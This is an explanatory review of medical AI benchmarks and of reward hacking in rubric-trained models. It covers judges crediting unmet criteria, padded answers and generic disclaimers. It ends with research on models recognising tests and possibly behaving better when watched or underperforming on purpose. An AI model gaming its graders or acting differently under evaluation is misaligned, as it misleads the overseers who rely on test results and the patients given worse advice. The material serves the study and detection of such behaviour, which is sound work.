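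Unlike exact matching, this criterion accounts for uncertainty. A physician has decided in advance that this case calls for doubt, so a model that confidently names a cause should lose the 5 points. Google Research also argues that yes-or-no questions make graders more consistent than rating scales do, because they leave less room for subjective interpretation.

But the criterion doesn't measure how uncertain the model was, or whether it identified the most important missing fact. A better answer might say that most headaches are harmless but that a sudden, severe one needs emergency care. It would earn the same 5 points as a general remark that headaches have many causes. A model could earn those points on every such question by routinely including a general remark, which is the rubric-fitting described in the first section. The guidance for physicians who write rubrics for *ClinConsensus*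 (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, includes checking whether a system has given generic disclaimers such as "please consult a physician" instead of substantive advice.

The word "appropriate" also leaves the hardest decision to the judge model. *ExecRubrics* (2026) makes this objection to criteria such as "does not overstate certainty", which a grader still has to interpret. Physicians can avoid the problem by being more specific. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first one or two sentences, and takes away 10 for never doing so. It also gives 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant mentioned fluids but didn't advise calling for help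 or specify a dose, so it scored

$$\frac{7 - 10}{10 + 7 + 8} = -12\%$$

It would have scored 68% with the call for help in the first sentence. With the call in the fifth, it would have avoided the penalty but missed the 10 points, scoring 28%. Two yes-or-no criteria can therefore distinguish three levels of urgency, but somebody has to write them for each case.

Rubrics can also favour long answers. Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, the largest share. Inspect Evals reports that physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%, while the models of April 2025 scored 49%. The physicians probably scored lower because they wrote short replies that left out many of the points the rubrics listed, rather than because they knew so much less medicine. OpenAI's later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for response length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

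General criteria can miss errors that specific ones catch. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries Google shows above its search results. Of the summaries graded on a general criterion about factual errors, 93.4% passed. But where physicians had named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made such a claim. Even among summaries that passed the general check, 28% made a claim the physicians had warned against.

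### Checking the judge model against physicians

OpenAI validated GPT-4.1 as the judge model by comparing its marks with physicians' marks on whether answers met certain criteria. It used macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and on "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 answers, GPT-4.1 reached 0.707, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

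A consistent grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, even if its medical judgement is no better than theirs, so GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians doesn't show that it judges medical answers better than they do. Suppose 70% of physicians would mark a criterion as met. Two physicians picked at random would agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), but a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with a random physician 70% of the time.

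The check also covered only 34 "consensus" criteria, which HealthBench reuses across many conversations. In the part of the benchmark that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and GPT-4.1 may grade those more or less accurately. Whether an answer mentions a double dose of warfarin seems easier to judge than whether it hedges appropriately, but the validation doesn't test this.

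Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. When Inspect Evals ran all 5,000 conversations with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22%, compared with 16% in OpenAI's results, though GPT-4o scored 32% in both. On 250 of the Hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. The smaller sample may explain part of that difference, but 18 points is more than ten times the standard error. HealthBench scores from different judges are therefore not reliably comparable.

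### Where the physicians disagreed

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 physician marks that OpenAI had collected for its validation. Each mark records whether one physician thought an answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the answer-criterion pairs. If they had marked at random, with 77% of marks being "met", they would have disagreed on about 35%.

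Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the marks into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was for | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first share is small because few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. A variance of 0.0043 gives a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would mark about 7% more of the criteria as met. Replacing the strictest graders would therefore reduce disagreement only slightly. The second share comes from answers meeting some criteria much more often than others.

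The figures are shares of the variance in the marks, so the third is not the share of disagreement that nobody can explain. Marks also vary because some answers are better than others, and physicians can agree about that. The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate this variation from disagreement between physicians. The variance between physicians marking the same answer is half the chance that two of their marks differ, or about 0.11. This is about 61% of the total variance, and nearly all of it falls in the last row of the table. So of the 81.8%, roughly 58 points come from physicians disagreeing about the same answer, and the other 23 or so from differences between answers.

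When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement between physicians directly, the choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of it. Medical specialty, the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion explained very little. Some of the disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but this can't be measured because no physician marked the same answer twice.

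The type of uncertainty in the conversation did make a difference. OpenAI's physicians had separately labelled some conversations as lacking information that the user could have supplied, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no clear answer. The rates of disagreement were:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Disagreement | Odds compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | |
| Inherent medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 times (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
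| Missing or unclear information | 28.0% | 2.55 times (2.13 to 3.06) |

The second row is surprising because doctors might be expected to disagree most about cases where medicine has no clear answer. They didn't, possibly because they were grading answers rather than making diagnoses. Two doctors can disagree about the cause of a symptom but agree that the model should have expressed doubt, and that it did. When the user leaves out an important fact, each doctor may assume something different about the patient. One might think the model should have asked, and another that the general advice was good enough. The pattern across criteria fits this explanation, since doctors disagreed most on seeking context (30.0%) and least on hedging (19.2%).

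Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that filling these gaps in the conversations could reduce disagreement. This is plausible, but the labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and the conversations with missing information may also have had criteria that were harder to judge. A direct test would add the missing facts to the same conversations and have physicians mark them again. However, the completed conversations could no longer be used to test whether a model asks for missing information.

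HealthBench's score doesn't show these splits. Exactly two physicians marked 94% of the pairs of answer and criterion, so most disagreements were ties, but the judge model still has to choose a side. In the ibuprofen example, suppose the second answer says that the dose "depends on weight" without directly asking for it. If physicians split evenly on whether this meets the 8-point criterion, the answer scores either 75% or 35%, depending on which of two defensible readings the judge takes. Averaging over 5,000 conversations will mostly cancel random choices, but it won't remove a consistent preference for one side. Developers who train models on such rubrics may teach them that preference.

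### AcuityBench: keeping the disagreement

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps cases on which physicians disagreed. It tests judgments of how urgently a person needs care, on four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The 914 cases come from five existing datasets, including HealthBench. Five emergency physicians from a panel of 20 independently rated each case whose original label didn't fit the scale. They could choose two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable.

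The benchmark has 697 consensus cases and 217 ambiguous ones. Its formula sets a high threshold for ambiguity, counting even a three-to-two split between neighbouring levels as consensus. Every ambiguous case therefore includes two physicians at least two levels apart, such as one who would wait weeks and another who would send the patient to the emergency department immediately.

On ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of physicians' ratings with the spread of each model's answers over five attempts. None of the 12 models closely matched the physicians, and most models' answers were more concentrated on one level. If three physicians choose one level and two choose another, a model that always picks the first level would get full marks when graded against the majority vote, but this comparison would show that it missed the disagreement.

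Small samples account for part of the distance in this comparison, since two panels of five physicians would also rarely match each other exactly. Variation between attempts is also different from telling a patient that the case is uncertain, because a good doctor might give the same advice every time and explain that others would advise differently. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 was given the physicians' ratings and had to explain why the physicians disagreed. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases rated its account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every case, but agreed with its chosen level in only ten.

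Linzmayer and colleagues tested each model in two ways on 527 consensus cases in which one level was clearly right. The model either picked one of the four levels or replied in ordinary conversation, from which a judge model inferred the level. All 12 models gave less urgent advice in conversation. This helped on the milder cases and hurt on the more serious ones, so five models were significantly more accurate in conversation, three were less accurate and four showed no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the largest drops in accuracy, from 85.3% to 71.9%, and the share of cases where its advice was not urgent enough rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. In emergencies, the models often began by suggesting a call to the doctor and mentioned the emergency department only later, as a precaution. HealthBench's rule about the first one or two sentences targets the same fault.

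AcuityBench can't replace HealthBench's tests of context. It excluded 76 HealthBench cases before the physicians rated them, mostly because the cases contained too little information. One read only "infant crying 2 hours". A model should probably respond to that case by asking questions, but no level of urgency would be the right answer.

### The Oxford trial: models alone and with users

HealthBench and AcuityBench both grade what a model writes, but the benefit to a patient also depends on what the patient tells the model and does with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. Andrew Bean, who ran the trial with colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, also led the review of 445 benchmarks described in the first section.

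Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each up to two scenarios to treat as their own, and asked them to choose the level of care and name the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups completed 600 responses.

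| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot chose the level of care about as well as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. On their own, the models were much better at naming conditions than at choosing care, so user interaction explains more of the problem with naming conditions than with choosing care.

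The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users gave incomplete information in their first message, and only seven of those added more later. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

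The models also responded inconsistently. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the usual kinds of test predicted these results. The models mostly passed relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and sometimes scored above 80% on topics where their users scored below 20%. When the team replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also didn't struggle with the same scenarios as real people.

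The trial didn't test HealthBench, which came out after the data collection. HealthBench rewards models for asking questions, which addresses one of the failures the trial found, since a model that asked about missing symptoms would have had more information. But the benchmark grades only the model's reply, so it can't show whether the user would answer the question, or would understand and follow the advice. The trial's participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people who are actually ill might describe them more fully or pay more attention to the replies.

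The trial's results are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. Newer models may ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions, but higher benchmark scores alone wouldn't show that people use them more successfully. Ravichandran and colleagues cite more recent and encouraging evidence from clinicians, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the healthcare provider Penda Health covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians who used an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They were trained to know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to reject, and the public had the most trouble with these tasks in the Oxford trial.

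## Training models against rubrics: higher scores, worse answers

Developers also use rubrics like HealthBench's to train models, so the score affects what a model learns to write. In May 2026 a team at Scale AI trained small models this way and found that their answers could score higher on a rubric while getting worse by other measures. Sometimes the judge model gave credit for criteria the answers had not met. In other cases the answers met the criteria, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

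### From a checklist to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer the model gives. In mathematics and coding, a program can compute the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Most questions about health have no such check. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper, uses a rubric instead, and treats the program's check as a rubric with a single criterion, correctness.

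The model first writes several answers to the same prompt. A judge model then decides which of the rubric's criteria each answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the Scale AI study, turn those decisions into a reward as follows, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $z_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k z_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-z_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

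HealthBench subtracts points for a fault, while this formula gives points for avoiding one. The training method, GRPO, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The invented ibuprofen rubric in the previous section had criteria worth 8, 7, 5 and −9 points. Under this formula, the answer that gave a dose without asking for the child's weight earns 12 of 29 points (41%). The answer that only asked earns 24 (83%), and the one that asked but gave a dose anyway earns 20 (69%). If these three were the model's whole group of attempts, the average would be 64%. The third answer is above that average, so training would encourage it even though it contains a possibly dangerous dose.

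Researchers speak of reward hacking when training raises the measured reward while moving the model away from the goal the reward stands for.

### The Scale AI experiment

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs substantially more to run. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt.

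Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that played no part in the training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

### Credit for criteria the answers had not met

To measure the first failure, the team tested the model on 300 prompts after every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

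$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous test, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
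| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rate is easier to interpret than its level. A judge that is inconsistent on a borderline criterion may reject it in one test and credit it in the next, so new credit is likely to contain more mistakes than old credit. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, leaving mistakes as a larger share of the new credit. But under GPT-4o-mini the training reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the model was evidently learning to earn credit that the panel would not give. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 24.6% to 37.9% at step 250 and then fell to 36.0%.

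HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, showed much the same pattern. The medical model trained under GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, still above where it started. The one trained under GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6%. When the team repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with models two and four times as large, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

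GPT-5.4 then wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. They fell into three groups of similar size. One of the study's criteria requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. These invented answers show how a judge could go wrong on it:

- **Part of the criterion (36.0% of cases).** The answer says that plasma rises more than red cells but doesn't mention dilution.
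- **Implied content (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge infers that the writer had dilution in mind.
- **The wrong level of detail (29.4%).** The answer says that pregnancy affects blood volume, and the judge accepts it because the topic matches.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many such errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics, not from one model's weaknesses.

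The panel can be wrong too. The team compared all the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, the measure OpenAI used to validate HealthBench's judge. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both, about the same as the panel. The comparison gives no reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B when they disagree, so some of the 15–21% in the table may be the panel's own mistakes. The experts had marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison doesn't cover answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge.

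### Answers that met the rubric and got worse

A more accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. To study this second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those (70%) the panel chose the trained model's answer with the rubric and the original's without it.

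The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Training under GPT-4o-mini lowered the overall rating by more than twice as much.

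The panel judged without the rubric, but it had instructions to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Training had produced answers close to the first description. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1, so an answer nearly three times as long would lose marks even if the same share of its claims were false. The study's correlations suggest that this happened to some extent, because answers that covered more of the wanted content contained more false claims but not a higher proportion of them. A patient would still read more false claims, but the 78.4% depends partly on how the team asked the question.

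*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports similar evidence, at least in medicine, from a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B. Two judge models compared answers without a rubric. Both usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but the size of the preference differed widely, with one judge choosing them in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%.

### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that answer quality fell because the rubrics mostly reward adding things. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on absence criteria, which require an answer to avoid something or be free of errors. Presence criteria are easier to write, because a rubric can list facts that a good answer should mention but can't list every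 false or irrelevant thing it might say.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. An answer has to use two medical names for the injury at least twice each, include a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and give a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Another criterion asks for a brief, direct statement of the age range. A single sentence with the correct ages would answer the question but fail most of the criteria.

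During training, the share of presence criteria that the medical model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 points of reward ($0.902 \times 14.9$). Failing every absence criterion would have removed only 4.4 points ($0.086 \times 51.6$), so the model's reward would still have risen by about 9 points. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which looks like rubric-fitting.

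This evidence is correlational. The team did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, so it can't conclude that the balance caused the decline. It also ran each training set-up only once. It tested this second failure only on the 7-billion-parameter model, which may make more mistakes than a larger one when writing at length. All the quality judges were language models, which may share preferences that doctors or patients don't have.

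### Changing how the reward is calculated

Two later studies changed the reward and observed what happened, which is stronger evidence about causes. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same base model and the same rubric collection. They describe the usual reward as a measure of recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Their reward, FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary to meet the rubric. If precision $P$ and recall $R$ count equally, the reward is

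$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, six of them correct and necessary, and covers 60% of the rubric. Its reward is 0.60. The model then adds ten more sentences, only one of them useful, and coverage rises to 70%. The usual reward would rise to 0.70, but precision drops to 7 in 20, so $F$ falls to about 0.47.

GPT-5.4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's without using a rubric. On medical prompts, the model trained with the usual reward won only 10.6% of the time, while the one trained with FORK won 68.0%. On HealthBench's prompts, the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. FORK's answers covered about as much of the rubric and were much shorter. Part of this gain was expected because GPT-5.4 had the same instructions as in the Scale AI study, which told it to consider the errors and padding that FORK penalises. The result still supports the idea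 that the usual reward makes answers worse by not penalising unnecessary material. However, FORK may treat useful material as unnecessary if the rubric omits it, such as an important warning that the rubric's writer forgot.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the worse answers to adding up points across criteria, which lets a model that misses the most important advice make up the loss with easier criteria. To test this, the team edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases before any training. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

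After training, the model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-consensus criteria, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

The team then grouped the same criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of them. This recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids its points, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length alone did not explain the loss.

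Rubric training did not make answers worse in every domain. In the same study, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and in writing they almost never chose the original. A missed decision may matter less in an essay than in medical advice, and the judges may also have liked longer essays.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves or the judge. All the answers in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to seem well organised, then raises the reward only some of the time.

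On average, dropping criteria changes an answer's lead over its group only by a constant factor, which has no effect once GRPO has standardised the rewards. The method must therefore work through the noise it adds. If $f$ is the share dropped and $d_k$ is how far the answer beats the group's average on criterion $k$, the variance of its lead is roughly

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 5 points on average. But the first lead is either 10 or 0, so its standard deviation is 5, compared with about 1.6 for the second. Training should therefore favour broad improvements more steadily than tricks that raise the score on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

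They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub and tested them on other benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench Hard, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a science benchmark. The peak scores were much closer, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it on ResearchQA. Dropout mainly reduced the later decline, from 21.5 points to 16.4. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have preserved more of the score than dropout did, but the developer would have needed to know when to stop.

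The medical gains are also uncertain. The largest, 3 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 23.2% to 26.2%. In a second run with the same settings, the model scored 23.1%, so the gain disappeared. The team ran nearly all its other settings only once. The science results are more convincing because scores rose at all three model sizes and both dropout rates. But the stronger judge still scored answers against rubrics, so these tests provide little evidence about the second failure, and dropping criteria can't add one that the rubric lacks.

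Another way to reduce the judge's errors is to use several judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Judges* that simply averaging the judges' marks did not beat the best single judge. They did better by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for gaps in a rubric before the model being trained can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. One language model deliberately writes such answers, and another confirms that the fault is serious. A third revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model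 approves. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the improvement did not come from much longer rubrics. The team also trained three small models with rubrics from each method, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

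The evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect. It led on every measure that corrected for length or formatting, which suggests that its models did not win by padding their answers. But the team didn't track whether the reward and an independent measure of quality diverged during training. The model that confirms faults can also make mistakes, which then end up in the rubric.

### Detecting when hacking begins

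A developer who knew when hacking began could stop training there. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The training reward under GPT-4o-mini could not be used this way because it kept rising almost to the end.

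In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a test environment called CHERRL. They planted a known bias in the reward, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and recorded the ordinary judge's score separately. They dated the start of hacking to when the biased reward diverged from the judge's score and the planted feature became common in high-scoring answers. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. A model trained on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

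The team also built an agent that searches the training records for signs of hacking without seeing the planted bonus. In five of six runs, it dated the start of hacking to within 16 steps. In the sixth it was 82 steps late, although the actual start was uncertain by more than 100 steps. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The main comparison included only runs where hacking had occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. A single planted bias is also probably easier to find than the mixture of biases in a real judge. CHERRL can help developers test detectors, but it doesn't correct the reward.

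### Rubrics or a single overall mark

Judges that give one overall mark can prefer long, confident or neatly formatted answers, so an overall mark isn't clearly better than a rubric. A rubric at least lets people see which criteria produced a score, and Mahmoud and colleagues used this to find both failures.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human choice 56.4% of the time without a rubric, 58.0% with a rubric it had written itself, and 85.3% with one written by people. For GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding figures were 40.2%, 46.7% and 73.4%. The team had selected many pairs because the worse answer was longer or looked more polished, so the scores without a rubric are lower than they would be on ordinary answers. This selection matters less for comparing the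 two kinds of rubric. Human-written rubrics led by 22 to 28 points for all seven judges.

These judges were marking finished answers, so the results don't show that a human-written rubric would still work if models were trained on it. They do suggest that having models write the rubrics, as RubricHub does, is part of the problem. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so it passes an answer that assumes 3% and fails one that asks, which would teach a model trained on it to make up the missing number.

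## Models that recognise a test or reason about its grader

Suppose a company tests whether a model will admit that it couldn't finish a task, and it does in 95 of 100 trials. The model may be honest in general, or it may have recognised the test and given the answer testers want. The transcripts could look identical, but users could expect the same honesty only in the first case. Recognition matters less on a test of ability, because a model that knows it is taking a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. But a model could still deliberately underperform on an ability test, or write code to pass hidden tests rather than to meet the user's needs.

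Models can often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". They mention it much less often, and the evidence that this recognition changes their behaviour is mixed.

### Telling tests from real use

In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. According to Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks*, the study used 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83. To calculate an AUC, researchers need the model to rate how likely each transcript is to be a test. If they then pick one test and one real conversation at random, the AUC is the chance that the test has the higher rating:

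$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}})$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If the ratings for tests and for real conversations form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 means that a cut-off halfway between them would classify about 75% of transcripts correctly, rather than 83%. It would miss about 25% of the tests and wrongly flag about 25% of the real conversations. If only one conversation in 100 were a test, about 3% of the flagged conversations would be tests. A model that behaved better whenever it suspected a test would therefore also behave better with many real users.

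In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models on 500 of the study's chat conversations, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that Needham and colleagues reported for people. Gemini's 0.83 is for the full dataset, so it doesn't show that Gemini beat people.

Training to follow instructions raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of only about 0.07. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found a clearer relationship with size across 15 models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, but they measured signals inside the models instead of asking for a judgement.

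### Familiar formats

Models may simply be recognising what benchmark questions look like. Kili Technology lists the clues that Needham and colleagues found, including test vocabulary, grading tools and lettered options. Very few people write to a chatbot in multiple-choice format, so a model could sort many transcripts correctly by format alone.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish tests from real requests. When real requests were rewritten as benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on examples in which format and purpose varied separately, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore carried information about purpose, but the first probe had mostly detected format.

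Nayan and colleagues found the same weakness in models' own judgements. On 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose, the best AUC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chats to 0.508, about the same as guessing.

The objection is therefore strong for small open models, but it doesn't make the benchmark scores reliable. If a model is more careful with multiple-choice questions, its score will still be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary requests, whether or not it has any concept of a test. If it has none, the problem would be a form of brittleness, and testers could fix it by writing their questions the way users do.

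### What Muse Spark wrote in its reasoning

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, measures how often Muse Spark showed signs, without being asked, that it suspected a test. A language model looked for these signs in Muse Spark's reasoning on a set of alignment evaluations, which test traits such as honesty. The report's summary gives rates of 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones, while the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%.

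The 17.6% figure averages six public benchmarks, weighting each equally. Muse Spark suspected a test in about 36% of its answers on two versions of DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model will deceive, but in only 7% to 12% on the other four. Weighting every answer equally instead gives 9.9% for public benchmarks and 1.2% for internal ones. The gap is still large, but its size depends heavily on the weighting.

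Suspicion was also defined loosely enough to include ambiguous hints. Muse Spark clearly recognised an evaluation in 3.9% of samples on average and was certain of it in 0.7%.

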